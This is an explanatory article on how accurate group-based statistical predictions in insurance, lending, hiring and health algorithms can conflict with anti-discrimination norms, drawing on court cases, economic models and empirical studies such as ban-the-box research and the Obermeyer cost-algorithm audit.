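# Accurate statistical predictions that conflict with anti-discrimination norms

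## When do accurate predictions conflict with norms against discrimination?

Insurers, lenders, employers and courts often use statistics about groups to predict how people will behave. Norms against discrimination, whether legal or moral, restrict the use of traits such as race, sex or age in decisions about people. Accurate predictions conflict with these norms when one of those traits, or something closely tied to it, helps predict the outcome. Using that information may make predictions more accurate, but it also means treating some people worse because of their group.

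Car insurance for young men is a long-standing example. In 1983 Michael Bates, a young, single man, complained that Zurich Insurance charged him a higher premium than it charged a young, single woman with the same driving record. Zurich set premiums for Ontario drivers by age, sex and marital status. The dispute reached the Supreme Court of Canada. According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Case summaries*, the majority accepted that young male drivers have proportionately more accidents than other drivers, and more serious ones. The majority also found the premium discriminatory on its face, but allowed it under an exemption for insurers. The Commission's *Human rights issues in insurance* describes Zurich's figures as "statistically valid, albeit discriminatory".

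### What is true in the case, and what people object to

*The Use of Gender in Insurance Pricing* (2010), a study by the economics consultancy Oxera for the insurers' trade association, used 2006 claims data from about 90% of the UK motor market and found that the average cost of claims per policy was higher for young men than for young women. Quotes that Oxera collected in 2010 were also higher for young men, but the gap narrowed by age 25 and disappeared by 35. Before British insurers had to stop pricing on sex, the average premium was £2,090 for men aged 17 to 25 and £1,360 for women of that age, according to UK Treasury figures in Insurance Times' *Treasury report says fall in premiums for young males could encourage riskier driving*.

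The claim that young men are riskier drivers than young women is easy to misstate, because it depends on what is measured. The UK's Department for Transport told a parliamentary committee that men made up 55% of young car drivers hurt in collisions in 2016, roughly their share of the distance young drivers covered, but 80% of those who died. Per mile, young women were therefore about as likely to be hurt as young men, but young men's crashes were more severe. Oxera reports that young men also claim more often, but it counts claims per policy, while the department compares injuries with distance driven, so the two findings may well be compatible. More recent government data in *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) show that male drivers aged 17 to 24 are killed or seriously injured at four times the rate per mile of all drivers over 25. That figure combines the effects of sex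 and age, and it doesn't directly measure the cost of claims.

People who object to the premium seldom dispute the average. One complaint is that the average may not fit the individual. Oxera's *Risk based pricing* (2013) concedes that some young men drive carefully and some young women drive recklessly. The philosopher Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, gives the same protest to an ambitious woman whose employer expects women to leave for family reasons: "Don't judge me by my group!" Another complaint is that a young man can do little to qualify for the lower premium. Dissenting in Bates's case, Justice L'Heureux-Dubé held that a correlation was not enough, because nobody had isolated sex, age or marital status in the insurers' statistics to see whether any of them caused accidents. She added that Zurich already priced drivers over 25 on their own accident records and the distance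 they drove, and could have done the same for Bates.

Insurers answer with a different idea of fairness. If young men's premiums pay for young men's claims, and young women's for young women's, neither group subsidises the other. Oxera calls this the group view and contrasts it with the individual view, that two people with the same record should get the same deal. The dispute can't be settled with claims data, because both sides can accept the same data and still disagree about what is fair.

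### The terms

Suppose an insurer wants to predict which of 100 drivers will make a claim this year, and 20 of them do. The **base rate**, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 20%. The **label** is the outcome that the insurer records and trains its model to predict, in this case a claim. Making a claim is different from driving badly, since careful drivers sometimes make claims and some bad drivers make none. A **risk score** is the probability of a claim that a person or model assigns to each driver.

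The insurer can check a score of 70% only across a group of drivers, because a single driver's year cannot show that the score was wrong. A score has **calibration** if, among people of each group who receive score *s*, a share *s* goes on to have the outcome. To act on the scores, the insurer also needs a **threshold**, a score above which it acts, for example by charging more or declining cover.

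Suppose the insurer flags 25 of the 100 drivers as high risk, and 15 of those 25 make a claim. Three measures describe how well the insurer predicted claims, and they differ mainly in which group of drivers they use as the denominator.

| Measure | Counts | Out of | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged drivers who claim | all flagged drivers | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| False positive rate | flagged drivers who do not claim | all drivers who do not claim | 10 of 80, or 12.5% |
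| False negative rate | unflagged drivers who claim | all drivers who claim | 5 of 20, or 25% |

The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people without the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a widely used survey of the field, instead divides by everyone flagged. That would give 10 of 25, or 40%, which is 100% minus the PPV. Demanding equal false positive rates would then be the same as demanding equal PPV, and a well-known dispute between the two demands would make no sense.

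A **protected trait** is a characteristic that a law or moral norm restricts as a basis for treating people differently. **Direct discrimination**, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of such a trait. Zurich's separate price for young unmarried men is an example. **Indirect discrimination**, or disparate impact in the US, means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. Neither definition covers every use of a protected trait. Hinsch notes that a director may cast a black actor as Martin Luther King, and that a police force may have good reason to consider origin when it picks officers for an immigrant neighbourhood. He concludes that whether a use is wrong depends on the purpose and setting of the decision, so a list of suspect traits is not enough to identify the wrong uses.

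### A lending example

A hypothetical case can leave out the doubts about data and motives that come with real ones. In this one, a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and membership of A or B is a protected trait. The bank's model gives every applicant one of two scores. In both groups, applicants with a "high" score have a 60% chance of default and those with a "low" score have a 10% chance.

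| | High scorers | Low scorers | Defaults | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 600 | 240 + 60 = 300 | 30% |
| Group B | 200 | 800 | 120 + 80 = 200 | 20% |

The scores are calibrated, the labels are correct and nobody at the bank dislikes group A. If the bank refuses all high scorers, the PPV is 60% in each group, but the bank refuses 40% of A's applicants and 20% of B's, and the error rates also differ between the groups. Any conflict with a norm against discrimination therefore comes from the accurate prediction itself, so better data or less prejudiced staff would not remove it.

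### Why a true statement about a group does not settle what to do to a member

In the example, members of A default more often than members of B, but 70% of A's applicants still repay. The group's default rate is also a poor guide to any applicant about whom the bank knows more. Once the bank has an applicant's score, in this example, group membership adds nothing to the prediction. A low scorer from A has a 10% chance of default, the same as a low scorer from B, and a banker who treated her as a 30% risk because of her group would be making a factual mistake.

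Suppose instead that the bank has no scores and knows only each applicant's group. It needs to know what a mistake costs, as well as the base rates, to decide whom to refuse. If it earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £3,000 on a default, it breaks even at a default risk of 25%. It would lose an average of £200 on each loan to A and gain £200 on each loan to B, so a bank that cares only for profit refuses everyone in A, including the 700 who would have repaid. If the base rates stay the same but a default costs £2,000, the average loan to A earns £100 and the same bank lends to everybody.

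Whether an accurate prediction conflicts with these norms also depends on how it is used. Several scholars discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give the example of a model that wrongly flags more black prisoners than white ones as high risk. This looks unfair when a flag means longer confinement, but much less so when it brings helpful services. Institutions also sometimes deliberately ignore known differences in risk. Airports scan every passenger's bag even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people think this uniformity makes the procedure fair. They may be wrong, but no one could show that with better statistics on passengers.

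### Why deleting the trait leaves proxies behind

Removing the protected trait from the data is an incomplete remedy because other data contain much of the same information. A permitted variable that contains much of the information in a protected trait is called a **proxy**, and the usual example is a postcode.

In the lending example, suppose the bank knows only whether each applicant lives in North or South, and not their group or score. The city is segregated, with 800 members of A and 200 of B in North, and the reverse in South. Assume that where people live has no effect on whether they repay, so members of A default at 30% and members of B at 20% in both areas. North then has 240 + 40 = 280 defaults among 1,000 applicants, and South has 60 + 160 = 220. A model that uses only postcodes will correctly estimate the default risk as 28% in North and 22% in South. With the break-even point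 at 25%, the bank refuses everyone in North, which is 80% of A and 20% of B, without knowing anyone's group. The members of B in North are refused because most of their neighbours belong to A, which has a higher default rate.

Suppose occupation is a second clue that splits the groups 80 to 20 in the same way, independently of postcode. Applicants with both the postcode and the occupation typical of A then default at 29.4%, and those with both features typical of B at 20.6%. These rates are close to the 30% and 20% the bank would have seen if it had kept the trait. A model with hundreds of such clues can recover nearly all of the deleted information, even if nobody intends it to.

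Insurance pricing works on the same principle. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a study of a real motor insurance portfolio. In that study, standard pricing models without ethnicity as an input would charge young members of one minority ethnic group more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on price. Oxera warned in 2010 that banning the use of sex in pricing would lead insurers to rely more on correlated factors such as occupation and engine size. It said truly neutral prices would require removing every correlated factor, which it thought very costly if not impossible. Oxera's client had an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic above does not depend on the client. An expert from a price-comparison site says in Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* that men in Britain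 still tend to pay more than women. That gap is weaker evidence of proxies than the City study, since men may also have costlier driving records, which insurers may price directly.

Real postcodes are harder to classify because they usually have some predictive value apart from their correlation with race. A US ZIP code also reflects income and wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one definition under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected trait. ZIP codes would not be proxies under that definition. Under another, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains the correlation. ZIP codes would then count, because housing segregation helped produce their correlation with race. The choice between these definitions is partly moral, so a lender cannot settle it by measuring correlations more precisely.

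### Belief, statement and decision

If a protected trait can still be inferred after it is deleted from the data, we need to specify more exactly what a norm against discrimination forbids. An underwriter can believe that young men cost more to insure, an insurer can publish this in a table, as a government can in a road-safety factsheet, and the insurer can charge Bates, a young man, more. Someone might object only to the higher price.

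Insurance laws have often restricted the use of statistics in decisions while allowing or even requiring their publication. According to Oxera, the European Union's 2004 Gender Directive let member states permit sex-based premiums only where accurate data supported them and the data were published and kept up to date. Ontario insurers may still generally charge more to drivers who are under 25, male or single, according to the trade magazine Plans & Trusts (2024), while British insurers may not price on sex. This difference does not rest on a disagreement about how young men drive.

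Other objections concern statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a finding that online searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding ones to return a result about an arrest record. Scholars who speak of representational harm object to what such results convey about a group, even though the search engine itself doesn't deny anyone a loan or a job. Some hold that the results can be unfair even when they match real frequencies. A norm on belief would go further and require the underwriter not to hold the view, or to hold it only on stronger evidence than usual.

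Risk scores make it harder in practice to separate a prediction from the decision based on it. When a bank's software refuses every loan applicant whose estimated probability of default is above a threshold, calculating the probability is almost the same as refusing the loan. The bank could still keep the same scores and change how it uses them.

Whether an accurate prediction conflicts with a norm depends on which of the three the norm governs. If fairness required the underwriter to think that young men cost no more than young women, the claims data would be evidence against the norm. If fairness only forbids him to charge for the difference, he can accept all the data and still have to charge Bates the same price as the young woman, and other customers will have to cover the cost. Do fairness norms require people to deny such facts, or only forbid them to act on them?

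## Why would an unprejudiced decision-maker treat groups differently?

Zurich could charge Michael Bates more than a young woman without anyone at the company disliking young men. It knew little about how any one customer drove, and his age and sex helped it guess how he did. Economists use the term **statistical discrimination** for treating people differently by group because group membership helps predict an outcome, rather than out of dislike.

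Statistical discrimination differs from **taste-based discrimination**, which the economist Gary Becker modelled in 1957. Becker's employer dislikes working with members of some group and will give up money to avoid them. Suppose a worker from that group would bring in £500 a week, but the employer acts as if hiring her carried an extra cost of £50, and so offers at most £450. A rival without the dislike can hire her for £460 and keep the remaining £40. Becker's employer therefore tends to lose out under competition, while a statistical discriminator tends to gain if the statistics are right, because group membership then improves the employer's guess about a worker's productivity.

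### When one group has a lower average

Edmund Phelps set out the standard model of statistical discrimination in 1972. An employer wants to know an applicant's ability but sees only the applicant's group and a score on an imperfect test. The best prediction combines the two:

predicted ability = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × test score

Here γ (gamma) is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from real differences in ability rather than luck. The employer can ignore the group if γ is 1, but can use only the group mean if γ is 0, because differences in scores within the group are then entirely due to luck.

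Suppose γ is 0.5, group A has a mean ability of 100 and group B has a mean of 90. One applicant from each group scores 110.

- For the applicant from A, the employer predicts 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 110 = 105.
- For the applicant from B, the employer predicts 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 110 = 100.

The predictions differ because an unusually high score is partly luck. A score of 110 is 10 points above A's mean and 20 points above B's, and with this test about half of any such excess is luck. Among people who scored 110, true ability would therefore average about 105 in A and about 100 in B.

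Suppose the employer hires anyone whose predicted ability is at least 104. Applicants from A need a score of 108 and applicants from B need 118. The employer applies a single standard to predicted ability, but rejects someone from B who scores 115 while hiring people from A with lower scores. Legally, this is direct discrimination, even though the employer has no preference for workers from either group.

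Phelps's model takes the group means as given. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1973 that employers' beliefs can also create the difference between those means, if people who expect rejection see no point in acquiring skills.

### When the averages are equal but the test is not

Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain described another version in 1977. Both groups now have a mean ability of 100, but the test is more reliable for one of them. The same formula gives these predictions:

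| Test score | Predicted ability if γ = 0.8 | Predicted ability if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 116 | 110 |
| 80 | 84 | 90 |

The less reliable a test is, the closer an employer's predictions of ability will be to the average. This hurts strong applicants and helps weak ones, but the effects cancel out across a group. If two groups have the same average ability, an employer who pays people according to predicted ability will pay both the same on average, even if the test is less reliable for one of them. Aigner and Cain pointed out that an employer who dislikes risk might still pay that group less, because its members' ability is harder to predict.

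The effect can be much larger when the employer has to choose between hiring and rejecting. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give an example in which half the men and half the women who apply for a job are qualified. Among applicants who pass a test, 80% of the men are qualified but only 60% of the women, because the test measures women's skill less well. The employer gains 1 from hiring a qualified worker and loses 2 from hiring an unqualified one, so it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that an applicant is qualified, and it hires every man who passes and no women.

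### What better information about individuals does

In Phelps's model, better information reduces the difference in how the employer treats people from different groups with the same score. That difference is (1 − γ) times the gap between the group means, or 5 points in the example. If applicants sat four independent tests of the same quality and the employer averaged the results, γ would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. An applicant from A who averaged 110 would then get a prediction of 108, and one from B with the same average would get 106. With a perfect test both would get 110, so the employer would treat people of equal ability equally. However reliable the test, the average prediction would still be 100 for A and 90 for B, so an employer with a high cut-off would still hire a larger share of applicants from A than from B.

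In Aigner and Cain's version, making the test equally reliable for both groups removes the difference. This helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones who had benefited from the poor test. In Patty and Penn's example, if women took a second, independent test of the same quality, the employer would hire 26% of female applicants instead of none. About 69% of the women who passed both tests would be qualified, which is above the employer's two-thirds cut-off.

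Better information does not reduce discrimination that comes from dislike. An employer who takes 5 points off every group B applicant's score out of dislike will still do so when the test is perfectly accurate.

### Do employers know the true averages?

Employers in all these models know each group's average and how reliable the test is. Economists who call statistical discrimination "efficient" rely on that assumption. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) examines how often researchers check it, using 105 papers that tested for discrimination and were published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Researchers found discrimination in 102 of the papers. In 49, they tried to establish whether it came from tastes or beliefs, but they tested whether the beliefs were accurate in only seven.

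This is a serious gap because a false belief and a dislike can produce the same decision. Suppose an employer treats the applicant from B who scored 110 as a 97, when the correct prediction is 100. The employer may know B's true average and take off 3 points out of dislike. Or the employer may have no dislike and wrongly believe that B averages 84 instead of 90, which also gives a prediction of 97 (0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 110). A researcher who knows the true average and assumes the employer does too will report 3 points of prejudice in both cases.

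Errors can also hide prejudice. An employer who thinks that B averages 96 would predict 103 for the same applicant. If that employer then takes off 3 points out of dislike for B, the result is 100, the same as an accurate and unprejudiced employer would have reached.

To see how much this matters in practice, Bohren and colleagues ran an online hiring experiment. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, each saw 20 profiles of these workers and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave age, sex, nationality and details such as a favourite film or sport, but no test results. An employer who hired a worker received one cent for every correct answer, minus the wage, so a one-cent wage gap is comparable to a gap of one correct answer. The employers also estimated how well each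 group had done.

| Comparison | Gap in wages offered (cents) | Actual gap in correct answers | Gap that employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Indians minus Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Younger minus older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

Researchers often try to detect prejudice by comparing decisions with actual outcomes. Here that method would suggest prejudice against Americans, who got lower offers than Indians despite doing slightly better (a difference small enough to be due to chance). But the employers believed the Indians had done better by 2.72 answers, which is more than enough to explain what they paid.

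The method would also suggest prejudice against men, because their advantage in wages was 2.27 points smaller than their advantage in scores. Employers underestimated how far the men were ahead, which accounts for most of that shortfall. The rest is hard to interpret because employers risked losing money if they bid too high, and their caution may have narrowed all the wage gaps.

Bohren and colleagues then told the employers each group's true average and asked them to set wages for ten more workers. The premium for Indians halved, to about 1.07 cents, while the gap between men and women grew to about 1.69 cents. The evidence for this increase is weak in a simple before-and-after comparison, but stronger when each employer's earlier and later wages are compared, accounting for nationality and age. Correct statistics reduced discrimination where employers had imagined a difference and probably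 increased it where they had underestimated one.

The experiment shows that people can discriminate because of false beliefs without much prejudice, but it doesn't measure how common this is in real hiring. The employers were strangers bidding a few cents for answers to a maths quiz, and they had no earlier hires to learn from. A manager who has hired hundreds of people may have more accurate beliefs. But a manager who avoids hiring from a group because of a false belief gets few chances to discover that it is wrong.

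### When employers lost access to criminal records

"Ban the box" laws offer a test outside the laboratory. The box is the question on a job application about whether the applicant has a criminal record. The laws usually forbid employers to ask until late in the hiring process, and by 2021, 37 US states and 150 cities and counties had one. Supporters want people with records to get a fair hearing. A conviction does seem to reduce earnings. Rose (2020), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, found that quarterly earnings were about 30% lower three years after a first conviction than three years before it, with no such fall among people charged but not convicted.

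Ban-the-box laws limit what employers know about an individual applicant's criminal record, so Phelps's model suggests that employers will give more weight to group statistics, such as incarceration rates by race. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, cite an estimate that a black man born in 2001 has a 32% chance of going to prison in his lifetime, compared with 17% for a Hispanic man and 6% for a white man.

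For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws there barred employers from asking about criminal records on applications. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a record and whether his name was distinctively black or white. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Before the laws, white applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants. After the employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43%. Black applicants with records did better than before and those without records did worse, while white applicants with records gained the most.

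Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers have "exaggerated impressions" of how far conviction rates differ by race. A rough calculation supports this. If employers who could no longer see records had treated every applicant as a blend of a man with a record and a man without one, using the prison figures above as weights, the gap in callbacks would have grown from 7% to about 19%, well short of the actual 43%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the chance of ever going to prison is different from the chance of having a record when applying for a job. Also, an employer who calls only the applicants who look safest can turn a small difference in risk into a large difference in callbacks without any false beliefs, as in Patty and Penn's example.

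Because a callback doesn't always lead to a job, Doleac and Hansen studied employment itself. They used individual records from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey, for 2004 to 2014, and compared places that adopted the laws at different times. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to include people recently released from prison. After a law took effect, black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) less likely to have a job. Hispanic men were 2.3 points less likely to have one, but the evidence for this was weaker. Older black men without degrees became more likely to have a job. Doleac and Hansen interpret this as a sign of statistical discrimination, because employers who simply disliked black men would have had no reason to hire more of the older ones.

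Later work has put the employment result in doubt. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. The estimates from the Current Population Survey barely changed. But they found no significant effect in the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should detect an effect of that size more easily. Neither the make-up of the samples nor the survey weights explained the disagreement between the two surveys.

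Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the data to 2019 and found no statistically significant effect on the employment of young black men without degrees over the whole period. Their estimate for 2004 to 2014 was close to Doleac and Hansen's, but for 2014 to 2019 they estimated a rise of 2 points. One possible reason is that employers short of workers cannot fill their jobs if they rule out whole groups. Kaestner and Wang also found that the earlier fall came mostly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. Such laws seem unlikely to have had so large an effect on all employment, and Kaestner and Wang suspect that the result is spurious. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* supports that suspicion, reporting that this kind of discrimination does not appear to be present in public-sector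 hiring.

Agan and Starr's experiment is the stronger evidence, because they assigned race and criminal records at random. It shows that some employers used race more when they could not see records, but it does not show that fewer black men ended up in work. Many employers may have ignored the laws. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey of businesses in Minneapolis and St Paul, where 21% still asked about criminal records on application forms in 2016.

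The laws may not have done much for people with criminal records either. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, followed real applicants through the later stages of hiring at one large employer and found no change in job offers to people with records. That employer may not be typical, but the study covers stages that fictitious applicants never reach.

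Other kinds of information have had similar effects. According to EconoFact, an economics website, bans on checking applicants' credit histories reduced the rate at which black job-seekers found work by 7 to 16%. Doleac and Hansen describe research by Abigail Wozniak, who found that black employment rose by 7 to 30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest gains among low-skilled men. The tests, which many people had expected to hurt black applicants, seem to have let men who did not use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from their race.

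More information about applicants helps a group only if its members turn out better than employers had assumed. David Autor and David Scarborough studied a national firm as it introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants tend to score lower. The firm hired more productive workers, but the racial mix of its staff did not change. We would expect roughly this result if its managers had already been judging minority applicants fairly accurately.

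## How can a group statistic be accurate and still mislead?

A true average can lead people to a false conclusion, often because it measures something slightly different from what they want to know. Still, employers who believe a false average will misjudge applicants, and telling them the true one can help.

### When the label is not the outcome

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Many crimes go undetected, so developers often train risk scores on arrests instead. Suppose 30% of people released from prison reoffend in both group A and group B, but the police catch 60% of A's reoffenders and only 40% of B's. The police rearrest 18% of A and 12% of B. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that members of A are one and a half times as likely as members of B to be rearrested. A judge who takes the score as the risk of reoffending will wrongly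 conclude that members of A are more likely to reoffend.

This is **label bias**, where the recorded outcome differs from the outcome people care about, and differs more for one group than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions counting only arrests for violent crime as a partial remedy, since policing practices probably distort those less. Nobody has a complete record of offending to check this against, but in health care, researchers have measured both the label and something much closer to the real outcome.

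Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for high-risk care management. These programmes give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. The algorithm predicts what a patient's care will cost in the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

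The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races. Among patients with the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

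Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get time off work or reach a clinic. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that some doctors treat them differently. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

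To see how much this mattered, they ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation removed the whole gap in health, which is more than changing the label achieved. In a separate experiment, they trained three new models that differed only in their label and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

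| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness, so which model is more accurate depends on the programme's purpose. Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black; filling the same number of places by predicted illness would have raised that to 29.2%.

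The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### What later audits found

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the real patient records, so they released synthetic ones that imitate them. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues used these to convert the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions (*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, 2026). The predictions were accurate overall, averaging 1.35 conditions per patient when the actual average was 1.36. But they were on average 0.78 too low for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and too high for everyone else.

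That third included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients', so an error that affected sick people of both races affected Black patients more. Within that third, the score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. A model trained on illness had a much smaller overall racial gap (0.13 conditions) than one trained on cost. These figures come from synthetic data, and the real patients may differ.

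The same kind of label is common elsewhere in medicine. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* finds that all four of the hospital readmission models it examines predict the use of care rather than the need for it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The model underestimates the true risk of diabetes for every group because some cases are undiagnosed, but the error is largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

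The Hilltop Institute's *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events* (2024) reports no meaningful race or sex bias in a model that scores Medicare patients in Maryland. This is only partly reassuring, because Hilltop built and runs the model. The outcome the model predicts is also recorded only when patients reach a hospital, so a group with poor access to hospitals could look healthier than it is.

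Removing race from the inputs doesn't fix a bad label, since the cost algorithm never used race. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes advice from Obermeyer and colleagues to focus on what an algorithm predicts rather than which variables it uses. But the choice of variables can still matter if a developer has no better label. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses the same health data to show that leaving out some predictors can make a score both fairer and better at finding patients in need. For example, a patient who has rarely seen a specialist will probably cost less next year, whether or not she is ill. Including her past specialist visits in the score could improve a prediction of her costs but worsen a prediction of her needs.

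### A calibrated lender that ignores income

A score can also mislead when its label is correct. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and every applicant lives in Riverside or Hillside. High earners default 10% of the time and low earners 40%, regardless of group or where they live. Riverside has more low earners than Hillside.

| | High earners | Low earners | Defaults | Default rate |
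|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, group A | 320 | 480 | 32 + 192 = 224 | 28% |
| Riverside, group B | 80 | 120 | 8 + 48 = 56 | 28% |
| Hillside, group A | 160 | 40 | 16 + 16 = 32 | 16% |
| Hillside, group B | 640 | 160 | 64 + 64 = 128 | 16% |

The lender looks only at postcodes, so it gives everyone in Riverside a score of 28% and everyone in Hillside 16%. Both scores are calibrated for A and for B. The lender uses the earlier bank's break-even point of 25% (a £1,000 gain on a repaid loan against a £3,000 loss on a default). It therefore refuses everyone in Riverside, including 400 high earners with a default risk of only 10%, of whom 320 belong to A. It lends to everyone in Hillside, including 200 low earners whose risk is 40%.

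If the lender used income instead, it would lend to all 1,200 high earners and nobody else. Its profit would double from £360,000 to £720,000. Loans to A would rise from 200 to 480, while loans to B would fall from 800 to 720. A lender that cares about profit therefore has a good reason to ask about income. But a lender that wanted to avoid lending to A could ignore income on purpose, and checking calibration by group would not reveal this.

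The high earners in Riverside can do little about this unless the lender lets them show their income. The philosopher Grant, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, calls a similar problem "evidentiary unfairness": people in poor neighbourhoods who would repay a loan often lack the features that would let them prove it.

### Checking many overlapping groups

The lender's score passes a check on A and B but would fail one on high earners, because high earners with a score of 28% default only 10% of the time. **Multicalibration** extends the check to a large collection of overlapping groups, such as women, people over 60 and high earners in Riverside. In every group, people with any given score must have the outcome at the rate that score predicts, within a small margin of error.

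A developer can reach this by correcting one group at a time. In the example, high earners with a score of 28% default at a rate of 10%, so she would lower their score to 10%. She would raise the score of Riverside's low earners to 40%, and then do the same in Hillside. Each correction reduces the average squared error by the square of the gap times the share of people affected. For the first correction, this is 0.18² × 0.2, or about 0.0065. Squared error can't fall below zero, so if the developer ignores very small gaps and very small groups, she will eventually run out of corrections.

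This only works if the lender has recorded income and there are enough people in each group. The number of groups grows quickly, since twenty yes-or-no facts about each person give more than a million combinations. Modenesi and colleagues ran into this problem when they audited predictions of death in intensive care. They couldn't compare errors for Hispanic and White patients because most of the Hispanic patients came from too few hospitals.

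The philosopher Hu argues that no score can be calibrated for all the groups people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. Someone therefore has to decide which groups to check. Multicalibration also doesn't test whether the label measures the right thing, so a model could be multicalibrated for predicting medical costs and still underestimate how ill Black patients are.

### What a correlation leaves out

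A lender needs only a lasting correlation to predict defaults. If people in Riverside have defaulted more often for years and nothing important changes, they will probably do so again next year, whatever the reason. Some correlations don't hold outside the data they came from. Certain facial recognition tools learned to identify women partly by their make-up because the developers had trained them on photographs of celebrities, and the tools worked less well on other women.

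The lender cannot tell from a correlation, even a lasting one, what would happen if somebody intervened. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, say informally that X causes Y when setting X to different values changes the probabilities of Y's outcomes. In the lending example, moving a low earner from Riverside to Hillside would cut her score from 28% to 16% but leave her real risk at 40%. A city that moved people to Hillside to prevent defaults would fail, even though the statistic it relied on was correct.

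Data alone often can't identify the cause of a pattern, because different causal explanations can fit the same data equally well. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. For example, the fact that Black patients used less care than equally ill White patients doesn't show that they were simply less willing to see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Their use of care depended partly on who offered it, so the correlation between race and use of care could become a poor guide if a hospital changed its staff.

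Claims about a group also depend on what the comparison holds constant. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients had higher average medical costs than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but lower costs than White patients who were equally ill. Someone who heard only the first comparison might think Black patients received generous care, and someone who heard only the second might think they needed little care.

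### Differences that survive better measurement

Some group differences disappear when researchers measure them properly, but others remain. The road accident evidence that the Department for Transport gave to a parliamentary committee, mentioned earlier, includes an example of each. Young men and young women were about equally likely to be hurt per mile they drove. But men accounted for 80% of the deaths among young drivers and only about 55% of the distance, so per mile they died at more than three times the rate of young women.

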